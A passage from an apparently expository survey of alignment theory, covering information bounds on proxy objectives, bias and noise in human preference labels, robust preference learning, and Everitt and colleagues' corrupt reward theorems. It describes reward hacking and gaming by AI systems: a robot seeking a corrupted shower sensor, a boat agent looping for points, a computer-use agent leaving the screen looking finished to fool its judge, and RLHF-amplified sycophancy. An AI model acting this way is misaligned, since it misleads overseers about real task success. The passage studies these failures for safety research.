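Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a toy case. Each outcome is either safe, with reward 1, or unsafe, with reward 0, and one outcome in 1,000 is safe. Each outcome also has a random label from 1 to 1,000. The environment makes only the outcomes with one particular label attainable, so each outcome has a one in 1,000 chance of being attainable. The machine chooses the attainable outcome that the proxy ranks highest.

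The designer doesn't know which label the environment will pick, so to reach a threshold of 0.5, the proxy must rank a safe outcome first for at least half of the labels. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, identifying a safe one takes about 10 bits. Doing this for half the labels takes about 5 bits per label, averaged over all the labels. Being free to succeed on any half saves about one bit per label, which leaves D = 4. Since the rewards are independent, information about outcomes with one label doesn't help with the others. The proxy therefore needs separate information for each of the 1,000 labels, for a total of at least 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 bits.

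### Whether the number is astronomical

Marklund and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an "astronomical" number of bits. Whether the number is astronomical depends on the two factors. With T = 0.5 and q = 0.001, D is about 4 bits, and attainability determines the rest:

| Highest attainability of any outcome | Minimum information | Equivalent storage |
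|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 bits | half a kilobyte |
| 1 in a million | 4 million bits | half a megabyte |
| 1 in a trillion | 4 trillion bits | half a terabyte |

A person's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit. At a dollar per choice, four million bits would cost at least $4 million, which a large developer could afford, while four trillion bits would cost at least $4 trillion. Ordinary text and other sources of information about what people want also count towards the total number of bits.

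D itself grows slowly as q falls, from 4 bits when q is one in a thousand to only 9 when q is one in a million. It does not measure the length of an outcome's description. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But even if a history took terabytes to write out, 10 bits would be enough to point to a safe one on a shared list if one in 1,000 were safe. For D alone to reach a terabyte at this threshold, q would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

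It is therefore easier to argue for an astronomical bound from attainability. If an outcome is an exact history, down to the last log entry, its attainability could easily be far below one in a trillion. The theorem would then require more information than anyone could supply. But it also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, which is least plausible when outcomes are divided this finely. Two histories of an energy grid that differ in one log entry are almost certainly about equally good.

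### Testing the assumptions

Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second version, which divides outcomes into groups, with the same reward within each group and independent rewards across groups. The formula is the same, except that a is now the attainability of the most attainable group. A machine attains a group by bringing about any outcome in it, so this number can be much larger.

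How much larger depends on whether similar outcomes are attainable together. Suppose each outcome in a group of 1,000 is attainable with probability one in 1,000. If these probabilities are independent, the machine can reach at least one of the outcomes 63% of the time, and the bound falls from 4,000 bits to about 6. If the outcomes are always attainable together or not at all, the machine can reach one only 0.1% of the time, and the bound stays at 4,000 bits. Marklund and colleagues argue from the second case because they think similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. This is reasonable for outcomes that all depend on one obstacle, such as a missing permission. It is much less reasonable for histories that differ only in the timing of a message, because the machine needs to reach just one of them.

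The bound is small if there is even one group that the machine can nearly always reach. "The machine does nothing and people carry on as before" may be such a group. A proxy that rated that group highest would be safe but useless.

The theorem also assumes that what people want is independent of what is attainable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, gives a reason to doubt this. People want oxygen and live on a planet that has it, because they evolved there. The paper also calls an earlier definition of catastrophic performance based on unrelated goals "problematic", since it depends on what an agent pursuing such a goal would achieve. The new definition uses a baseline value, the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent, and an orthogonal value, the value of a very simple history unrelated to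 human preferences. In the building game Minecraft, such a history might consist of random blocks or empty air. The player's city would be gone, but the city the player would hate most would not replace it. In a small grid example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has undone half the baseline's benefit.

The new definition doesn't weaken the March theorem. When rewards are independent, any outcome chosen without regard to the true reward has the same expected value, so the primordial and orthogonal values are equal.

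The theorem covers only machines that fully maximise an objective that scores outcomes. It doesn't cover objectives that score actions directly, such as one that rewards imitating people. Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that current development methods produce. But they note that developers usually stop training early and deploy systems with fixed parameters, and that such systems don't explicitly maximise anything while in use. They leave open when such a system would behave as if it were maximising an objective.

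### A little optimisation can help

In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits a designer can communicate, some proxy within that limit raises true value above the contemporary level, provided the system optimises it gently enough. The system starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies, then weighs expected proxy reward against KL divergence from that mixture, much as RLHF does.

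The proof uses a proxy made of a small fraction of the true reward plus independent noise. Under slight optimisation pressure, the noise is as likely to raise true value as to lower it, while the true part always raises it. True value initially rises at a rate equal to that fraction times the variance in true value among the starting policies. For example, if two policies that looked equally good beforehand have true values of 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is 0.01. If the proxy contains 1% of the true reward, the rate is 0.0001 per unit of optimisation pressure.

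So the guaranteed gain may be tiny, and the theorem doesn't show how to find the point where more optimization pressure becomes harmful. It also relies on choosing a proxy whose errors are independent of true value, and a designer can't count on finding one.

### Whether there is one function to write down

All these models assume that a true utility or reward function exists, even if nobody can write it out. Some critics deny this. A utility function ranks any two options or scores them equally, but people's preferences may be incomplete, meaning that they neither prefer one option nor consider the two equally good. Suppose someone cannot choose between careers in nursing and music. If they considered the two equally good, an extra $100 a year for the musician would make them choose music. For many people it wouldn't, even though they would take the better-paid of two otherwise identical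 music jobs.

A reward model trained on comparisons can't represent this pattern. The Bradley-Terry formula gives all three jobs the same reward if people split evenly between nursing and either music job, but it requires a large gap between the two music jobs if people nearly always pick the better-paid one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that someone who has to choose between incomparable options may choose differently on different occasions, and will then look irrational to a machine that assumes complete preferences. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) adds that data on such choices cannot reveal a preference, because there is none. It argues that replacing preferences with the norms of a social role doesn't help, since those norms can conflict in the same way.

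*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) draws on impossibility theorems from ethics, which appear to show that any formal definition of what is good for a population violates some strong moral intuition. Eckersley suggests using objectives that leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or that spread probability over several complete rankings.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) rejects any fixed objective as a basis for robust alignment. The argument relies partly on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. On this view, better data won't reveal the right weights for trading them off, because there are none. A system could keep a list of every option on the Pareto frontier, but it would eventually have to act on one of them, which would require hidden weights, an arbitrary choice or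 a human decision. Specifying how people want such conflicts resolved wouldn't help either, because people's values conflict on that question too.

Spizzirri's second concern is that a capable system can change what a value means after someone has written it down. If an assistant builds emotional rapport with its users, they may explicitly approve actions that they would otherwise have refused, and their approval would still satisfy a rule that requires explicit consent. Spizzirri therefore argues that the problem is closing a specification to revision, and that periodic retraining only replaces one fixed target with another. The argument concerns known methods, and Spizzirri grants that it doesn't prove every possible fixed specification would fail.

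The usual defence of utility functions is that they are approximations. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which cites experiments that found people's preferences to be incomplete, concludes that utility functions are approximate representations "at best". An approximation can be good enough for many purposes. A widespread blackout is worse than a working grid by almost any standard, so a model of catastrophe doesn't need to settle how much liberty is worth relative to equality. Spizzirri also accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor from outside.

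This defence is weaker for a system that optimises hard. In the recommender example, changing only the weights took most of the resources away from two of the four attributes. If people's values don't determine the weights, the designer has to choose them arbitrarily, and a maximiser will follow that choice as far as its resources allow.

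## Random error and systematic bias in human judgements

A system that learns its objective from human judgements inherits the errors in them. Random errors cancel out as judgements accumulate, but systematic errors, which skew judgements in the same direction each time, remain. Collecting more judgements only makes the system more confident in the skewed result.

### Why noise and bias differ in kind

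Take two answers, A and B, and let p be the probability that a rater who makes no errors chooses A. Suppose each choice then flips with probability e, whatever the answers are like. This is pure noise, and raters choose A with probability

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If p is 70% and e is 0.2, raters choose A 62% of the time. As long as e is below 0.5, the observed share stays on the same side of 50% as p, so with enough labels the learner still ranks the two answers correctly. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which is equivalent to e = 0.05.

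Random errors in labels mostly increase the amount of data needed. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) prove for a simple class of policies that the shortfall in reward is at most proportional to 1/(1 − 2e) divided by the square root of the number of labels, where e is the probability that a label is flipped. Keeping the same bound as with error-free labels therefore requires 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, or about 2.8 times as many at e = 0.2 and 25 times at e = 0.4.

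A learner that ignores noise underestimates the gaps between rewards, and larger gaps shrink proportionally more. Under the Bradley-Terry model, noise that lowers a 70% preference to 62% cuts the inferred reward gap from 0.85 to 0.49. The same noise lowers a 95% preference to 77%, which cuts the gap from 2.94 to 1.21.

Bias depends on features of the answers, such as their tone. Suppose a correct but hedged answer has a true reward 0.6 higher than a confident wrong one, and unbiased raters would choose the correct answer 65% of the time. If the actual raters add 1.0 for a confident tone, the wrong answer leads by 0.4 and they choose it 60% of the time. The bias has reversed the majority preference, which random errors can't do when their rate e is below 0.5.

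More labels now make the majority more likely to be wrong. The chance that the majority favours the wrong answer is 75% with 11 labels and 98% with 101. With 1,001 labels, the chance of a correct majority is below one in a billion. If a model starts out giving each of the two answers half the time, training with a weak KL penalty (λ = 0.1) then makes it give the wrong one 98% of the time.

### How often raters agree

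Human raters often disagree in recent datasets. In *SocialArena* (2026), three raters each gave a comparison one of four labels. All three chose the same label on 39% of items, compared with 6% expected from random guessing, and all three chose different labels on 8%. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each item and were unanimous on about a quarter of them. *TaP* (2025) reports about 80% agreement between human raters.

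Some datasets have much higher reported agreement, which may reflect the removal of conflicting judgements. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for over 40,000 comparisons. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the weighted version counts large disagreements more heavily. Before calculating it, the developers kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair, and dropped the pair if even those differed widely. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.389 for an earlier dataset from the same series, with all the judgements kept. The two datasets used different rating scales, so filtering may not explain the whole difference.

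People also disagree with themselves. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated some of their comparisons after three days. They chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in only 59% of those where their first preference had been slight. If everyone had fixed preferences and erred at random with probability e, 68% agreement would imply e = 0.2, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. With so few comparisons, the true value of e could easily be 0.13 or 0.3.

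Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that raters always have a preference to measure. They found that one rater scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version. When raters scored requests that meant the same thing, 17% of their paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

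The less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and excluding them changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Part of this difference may come from the scale, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 will automatically look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether excluding the less consistent raters produces a better reward model.

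Consistency checks can also miss systematic bias. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every retest, even if the developers meant something else. Similarly, raters with the same bias will agree with one another. High agreement is therefore evidence of low noise, but it provides little evidence about bias.

### When disagreement is not error

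Suppose 60% of raters choose a short answer over a long one. Everyone may prefer short answers but err 40% of the time, or nobody may err and 40% of people may prefer long answers. The pooled labels would be the same, but the first case calls for giving everyone short answers and the second for adapting to each user. Asking the same people again would help tell these cases apart, because they would repeat their choice 52% of the time in the first case and always in the second.

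*Judging with Confidence* (2025) explains that the usual method, fitting one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's choices, implicitly treats differences between people as noisy readings of a single correct preference. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption on two datasets in which raters disagreed on 39% and 24% of pairs. In samples they examined by hand, more than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. Differences over length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other. Mistakes in the answers, which some raters may have missed or considered minor, played a part in 14% and 24%.

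The reward models they trained were about as decisive on contested pairs as on pairs where raters agreed. Predicting a distribution of rewards for each answer, instead of a single number, made it easier to identify the contested pairs, but identifying them does not establish which raters are right. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) concludes that when raters legitimately differ, a company that pays them can't be certain that any particular dissenting label is a mistake.

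### Which way raters lean

The best-known bias is a preference for longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several studies that found it, though *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds only a modest effect. Formatting can matter more. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. When only one answer had a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

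These figures don't separate style from quality, since a better answer may also contain a list. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore rewrote answers to change one feature at a time and compared which versions people and models preferred. Reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time. Language models used as judges chose the version that flattered the user about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it only about half the time. A developer who replaces human raters with AI judges may thus remove some noise but add a bias.

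*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites studies in which a confident tone raised people's trust even in wrong answers, and hedging lowered it. The operators of the French government's public site for comparing chatbots warn in *compar:IA* (2026) that confident or chatty answers may win votes there without being more informative. They add that many such effects come from ordinary human judgement rather than careless rating, so they are hard to remove during data collection.

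Agreement with the user is the most closely studied case, and the evidence is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far each answer validated the user's claims. Its measure is the share of comparisons in which raters chose the more validating answer, minus the share in which they chose the less validating one. The table gives this difference in percentage points for three datasets: HH-RLHF, whose paid raters played the role of users; Chatbot Arena, where real users voted; and Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries.

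| Claims in the user's message | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore appropriate, because the user was right. When the user was wrong, the preference was strong in one dataset and slightly reversed in another, so a correction that works for Chatbot Arena could do harm on other datasets. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a reward model trained mostly on valid claims may learn to reward agreement in general.

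*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how such a bias reaches the trained model. Even with unlimited data, the learned reward favours agreeing with a false belief whenever the log-odds that raters prefer agreement to correction are positive on average. This can differ from which answer wins more often. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but beats a tenth, excellent correction only 1% of the time. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward favours correction.

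Public reward models also scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions that contained a user's mistake. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-n selection amplified these differences, making agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

### How robust methods work

Several methods aim to learn well from faulty labels. They differ in what they assume about the faults.

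The simplest assumes a known flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues apply it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. If L is the usual penalty for the recorded choice and L′ is the penalty for the opposite choice, their method uses

((1 − e)L − eL′) / (1 − 2e)

At e = 0.2, the correction changes the penalties in the earlier Bradley-Terry example from 0.31 to −0.02 when the recorded choice is A, and from 1.31 to 1.65 when it is B. If a rater's real choice is A, the label is A 80% of the time, so the average penalty is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65, or 0.31, the same as without noise. In experiments on film reviews and dialogue, the correction was more robust to added flips than ordinary DPO. However, it doesn't help against bias. If raters choose the confident wrong answer 60% of the time, a correction for e = 0.2 raises the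 estimate of their real preference for it to 67%.

When feedback consists of verdicts of success or failure, the two kinds of mistake can have different rates. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, train agents that operate a desktop computer, using a vision-language model to judge from the final screenshot whether each task succeeded. Write f for the false-positive rate and m for the false-negative rate. Their corrected reward is

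(verdict − f) / (1 − f − m)

where the verdict is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If f is 0.1 and m is 0.2, a verdict of success earns 1.29 and one of failure earns −0.14. A real success then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a real failure averages 0. To estimate the rates, they set aside a third of their 7,560 tasks and had the outcomes labelled correctly. The best version raised success from 8.4% to 20.3% on a macOS benchmark, from 33.1% to 44.2% on Windows and from 28.3% to 43.2% on Linux. On average this was 5.1 points better than training on the raw verdicts.

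With constant error rates, though, a policy that succeeds more often also earns a higher average raw reward, so the correction can improve training but doesn't change which policy is best. The correction becomes inaccurate if the error rates depend on the situation, for instance because the agent learns to leave the screen looking finished.

Another approach assumes that only a few labels are wrong but makes no assumption about how. In an early example, *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) give every label its own adjustable error term and penalise the total size of these terms. This limits how strongly any single label can influence the reward. Suppose the model already favours B by a reward gap of 3, and a label says A. Ordinary training shifts the gap towards A with a strength of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the penalty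 set to 0.1, the strength is only 0.1.

Bukharin and colleagues' method beat standard training on three simulated robots, including when the simulated raters gave too much weight to the most recent events. They prove that it recovers the true reward if the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset. If a fixed share of labels is bad, such as 5%, the proven limit on the error never falls to zero, however large the dataset. If 60% of raters favour a confident wrong answer, the correct labels are in the minority and look like outliers.

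*Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) takes the most cautious approach, which is to train for the worst case. The method minimises the loss under the least favourable set of raters whose choice probabilities lie within a distance ρ of the observed ones. The paper proves that this worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty, proportional to ρ, on how far the policy changes the relative probabilities of two answers from those under the starting policy. For a single pair, this moves the observed preference towards 50% by ρ. At ρ = 0.075, the learner treats a 60% preference as 52.5%, and at ρ = 0.1 or more the preference has no effect.

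The experiment used 12 candidate answers per prompt and raters biased towards style by up to 7.5 percentage points. Robust training lowered the worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932, but it raised the loss under ideal raters from 0.6923 to 0.6931. A policy that has learned nothing gives each answer in a comparison a 50% chance of being preferred, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.6931. The robust policy was safe from biased raters mainly because it had barely changed in training. Ordinary training had also taught the policy very little, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but can't show whether the trade-off is worthwhile for a real language model.

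### What no method can learn from the labels

When most raters are wrong about which of two answers is better, none of these methods reverses the majority's preference. Correcting for flipped labels increases a 60% majority, limiting the influence of outliers favours the majority, and worst-case training at most ignores the preference.

A cleverer method could not do better with the same information. In the earlier example, the hedged answer was truly better by 0.6 and raters added 1.0 for confidence. In a second case, the confident answer is truly better by 0.4 and raters have no bias. Raters choose the confident answer 60% of the time in both cases, so any given set of labels is as likely in one case as in the other, and any method must respond in the same way to both. Always giving the confident answer loses 0.6 in the first case, and always giving the hedged one loses 0.4 in the second.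 Giving the hedged answer 60% of the time has the smallest worst-case loss, an average of 0.24 in either case, however many labels are collected.

Comparing raters reveals only part of their bias. *BA-DPO* (2026) splits each rater's bias into the average across raters and the rater's deviation from that average, and proves that a reward function can absorb the average but not the deviations. If half the raters add 0.8 for confidence and half add 1.2, the labels show that the groups differ by 0.4. But the labels would fit equally well if confidence really made an answer better by 1.0 and the two groups had biases of −0.2 and +0.2.

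Correcting the bias therefore requires information from outside the comparisons about its direction, and often its size. If we know only that raters overvalue confidence, the confident answer's real lead could be slightly below 0.4 or well below zero. Questions with known answers can be used to estimate the size, if raters are equally biased on questions that nobody can check. Rewriting answers to vary their tone or length can show how much these features affect choices, but deciding how much they should requires a normative assumption, meaning one about people's values that observation alone can't establish.

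Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for agreement that applies only when the user's belief is false, so using it requires knowing which beliefs are false and reliably detecting agreement. Cruder corrections can remove preferences that people really have. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which two methods for reducing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer.

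## Corrupted rewards and what can be recovered from them

The rater errors described so far depend on the answers that people judge. Feedback can also go wrong because of where a system is or what it has just done. Suppose a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports full reward. The sensor may be accurate everywhere else, so a designer who tests it only outside the shower will find no fault, but a robot that searches for the highest reward will still end up in the shower.

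Reward corruption is a gap between observed and true reward that depends on the system's situation. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) introduces the shower example and proves when a learner can and can't recover the true reward.

### The corrupt reward decision process

Reinforcement learning usually describes the world as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action. Every state has a reward, here between 0 and 1, and the system tries to collect as much reward as possible over time.

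A corrupt reward decision process adds a corruption function C, which can differ from state to state:

observed reward in state s = C_s(true reward in state s)

The corruption function C leaves the true reward unchanged in the kitchen but turns it into 1 in the shower, whatever its value. The system receives only the observed reward that C produces, while its designers care about the true reward.

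The model doesn't depend on what causes the gap, so it also covers software bugs, deceived supervisors and badly chosen scores. One of Everitt and colleagues' examples is a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. It lost every race but scored about 20% more than a winning run would have.

A learner doesn't know in advance which world it is in, so Everitt and colleagues judge a policy by its worst-case regret, the largest regret it has in any world it might face.

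### The No Free Lunch theorem

The No Free Lunch theorem for corrupt rewards states that if the possible worlds include every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r. The mirror world's corruption function undoes this reversal and then acts as the original one did. If the original function is C(x), the mirror function is C(1 − x). A house with two rooms shows the effect:

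| | Kitchen | Shower |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward in both worlds | 0.6 | 1 |
| True reward in the original world | 0.6 | 0 |
| True reward in the mirror world | 0.4 | 1 |

A robot observes the same things in both worlds, so its policy leads to the same behaviour in both. The two true rewards add up to 1 at each step, so its totals in the two worlds add up to 100 over 100 steps. A robot that spends 70 steps in the kitchen and 30 in the shower earns 42 in the original world and 58 in the mirror world.

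In general, suppose a policy earns G over t steps in the original world, and therefore t − G in the mirror world. Let M be the most that any policy can earn in the original world and m the least. The policy that earns m there earns t − m in the mirror world, which is the most anyone can earn in the mirror world. The policy's regrets are then

original world: M − G

mirror world: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

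The two regrets add up to M − m for every policy, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. To finish the proof, we choose the original world to be the one with the largest M − m. That difference is the greatest regret any policy can have in any of the worlds, and every policy has at least half of it in one world of this pair.

In the house, M is 60 and m is 0, so every policy has a regret of at least 30 in one of the two worlds. Splitting the time equally between the rooms gives a regret of exactly 30 in both worlds, and a more intelligent robot could not improve on that.

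The same difficulty arose with the confident and hedged answers in the previous section, where two explanations predicted identical data. A parallel result holds for preferences inferred from behaviour. The theorem is not surprising, since it allows corruption so arbitrary that the observed reward carries no information about the true one. Everitt and colleagues take it as a reason to state exactly how the two rewards are related. The two can differ greatly in all of their examples, and in the shower example the gap can be as large as the scale allows.

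### Expecting corruption is not enough

They assume instead that corruption is limited. Some states may be known to be safe, and at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can travel between any two states and stay in any state, and where good states are plentiful. For instance, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least 0.5.

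Two agents that both use Bayesian updating can have different objectives. A trusting agent maximises expected observed reward. A cautious agent allows for corruption by treating each observed reward only as evidence, and maximises expected true reward. Inflating observed rewards does not serve that objective, so one might expect the cautious agent to do much better.

Theorem 16 of the paper shows that, in some sets of worlds that satisfy all these assumptions, both agents still have a worst-case regret of 1 − 1/n per step in the long run, where n is the number of risky states. This regret is 0.9 with ten risky states and 0.99 with a hundred, out of a maximum of 1.

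An example with ten rooms shows why. Their sensors read 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and at most two rooms are corrupt. The cautious agent visits them all, then chooses one to stay in. It might distrust perfect scores and choose the room that reads 0.9. But the same readings would occur in a world where that room is really worth 0.1, the room that reads 0.1 is worth 1, and the other eight readings are correct. In that world the agent collects 0.1 per step forever, although it could have had 1.

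The same swap defeats an agent that prefers almost any other room. If the agent prefers the room that reads 0.1, no swap is needed, because it already does badly without corruption. Distrusting the highest reading therefore only changes which room's reading can mislead the agent.

Further visits don't help, because each room's reading is available only in that room and never changes. Corruption differs from random faults in this way. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) studies a setting where, with a small probability at each step, arbitrary values replace the learner's readings of the reward and the next state. Most readings in any state are then still correct, so a learner can compare many of them, which wouldn't help in the shower, where every reading is false.

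Theorem 16 is a worst-case result, which limits what can be concluded from it about the cautious agent. If the agent's initial beliefs were accurate, maximising expected true reward would be the best policy on average, and the worlds where it does badly might be rare. Everitt and colleagues point out that in their examples the corrupt states are exactly the ones that agents prefer, which would be very unlikely if corruption were random and is strong evidence against trusting the signal. A cautious agent would avoid the shower if its initial beliefs led it to distrust the right readings, but it can't learn which ones those are from the readings themselves. Choosing at random among high-scoring states, as a quantilizer does, gives a better worst-case guarantee.

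### Learning about one state from another

In the ten-room example, the system learns about each state's reward only from that state, so it has nothing to check a false reading against. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which a system in one state can receive reports about the rewards of other states. A corrupt state may garble every report the system receives there, but it doesn't affect reports received elsewhere, such as what a person in the kitchen says about showering.

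Their simplest example has two states with true rewards of 0 or 1, at most one of which is corrupt. Call them the kitchen and the shower:

| Type of feedback | Reports received in the kitchen | Reports received in the shower | Possible true rewards (kitchen, shower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | kitchen 0 | shower 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | kitchen 0, shower 1 | kitchen 0, shower 1 | (0, 1) |

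With ordinary feedback, the robot can rule out only (1, 0), because that would require both rooms to be corrupt. The shower's true reward could still be 1 or 0. With decoupled feedback, the robot receives the same complete set of rewards in both rooms. If any of those rewards were false, both rooms would be corrupt, so they must all be true.

Reports from two rooms are not always enough to determine a room's reward. If the report received in the kitchen gives the shower a reward of 0 and the report received in the shower gives it a reward of 1, one of the two rooms is corrupt, but there is no way to tell which. A report from a third room determines the correct value, since at most one of the three reports can be wrong.

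More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, a system can recover all the true rewards when it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q reports are wrong and more than q are right. The right ones agree, so a majority vote gives the true reward. If up to 10 states may be corrupt, observing each state's reward from 21 states is enough.

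Under this condition, Everitt and colleagues prove that a system can learn the true reward function in a finite expected time and that the cautious agent's average regret falls to zero. The agent reasons in the same way as when it failed in the ten rooms, but now it has better data. The learning method used in the proof is impractical, however, because the system wanders at random. For ten states and four actions, with every state reachable from any other in three steps, the bound on the expected time is about 49 million steps.

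Sources of feedback differ in how well they meet the condition. Careful human evaluations can meet it if the system receives them in a safe place, such as the laboratory that built it. Stories about human life can describe almost any state, and a system can read them almost anywhere.

Watching people act is a borderline case, because a person's actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. Suppose that whenever a robot is in the shower with someone, it perceives the person trying to stay. The person may want to stay, or they may be trying to leave while the shower garbles the robot's perception. If they end up leaving half the time in either case, the robot can't tell which is true, and it will stay in the shower if it considers corruption unlikely.

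### Whether human judges meet the condition

Everitt and colleagues say that their condition suits faulty sensors, whose errors depend on the system's state and not on what it is querying. They suggest that irrational or mistaken people need a different analysis. If raters overvalue confident answers, the error depends on the answer, so the system receives the same wrong report in the laboratory as anywhere else. Every state in which it can query the raters then counts as corrupt.

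One could apply the voting rule to judges instead of states. It would then require that at most q judges are wrong about any item and that the system consults more than 2q judges. The majority must therefore be right about every item, which it isn't when most judges share a bias.

AI judges often make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. The panel's vote was right on 72% of 1,000 items, but would have been right on about 94% if the models had erred independently. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

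If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Here φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. No number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Weighting the votes more cleverly hardly helped. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which much stronger ones have since replaced, so newer panels may behave differently.

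Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. People therefore seem to share fewer errors than these models. But Kohli treats the majority's answer as correct, so the estimate cannot include errors that most people make, which are the ones that make a majority vote wrong.

The proof also assumes that all the honest reports agree exactly, but honest people often disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues say that people sometimes form a preference on the spot from cues in the question. In those cases, there may be no fixed true reward for the reports to agree on.

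Some human errors resemble the shower. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether a rater's condition while labelling distorts the labels. If raters become careless at the end of a long shift, for example, a developer could ask them again the next morning, which is a form of decoupling. This would fail if everyone worked under the same pressure.

Even where a majority is usually right, somebody has to supply q. Recent theory still assumes that such a number is known. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), an adversary sees each correct label before deciding whether to flip it. The learner knows an upper limit on the number of flips, but nobody can determine such a limit from a set of human judgements.

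The other half of the condition, a source known to be safe, is more promising. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) simulates evaluators, most of whom share a bias. In one test, a grid contains lava worth −50 points and "candy" worth 0. Four fifths of the evaluators report that the candy is worth 10 and the lava −1. Occasionally, the system receives a trusted score for the state it is in. It then multiplies each evaluator's weight by e^(−η × error), where the error is the difference between the evaluator's score and the trusted one. With η = 0.1, a single trusted score for the lava reduces the biased group's share of the total weight from 80% to about 3%.

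Consensus methods stopped working once more than half of the evaluators were biased, which is also where the 2q condition fails. The spot checks still worked when 80% of evaluators were biased, but failed at 100% because there were no honest evaluators left to trust.

Like questions with known answers, the spot checks help only if an evaluator's checkable errors predict the errors that the system can't check. This was true in the simulation, where the same evaluators misreported both the lava and the candy. But a rater who gets every checkable fact right and overvalues confident prose would keep full weight. Ghasemi and Crowley also wrote the trusted checks by hand, which they regard as the main limitation.

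### Decoupled approval

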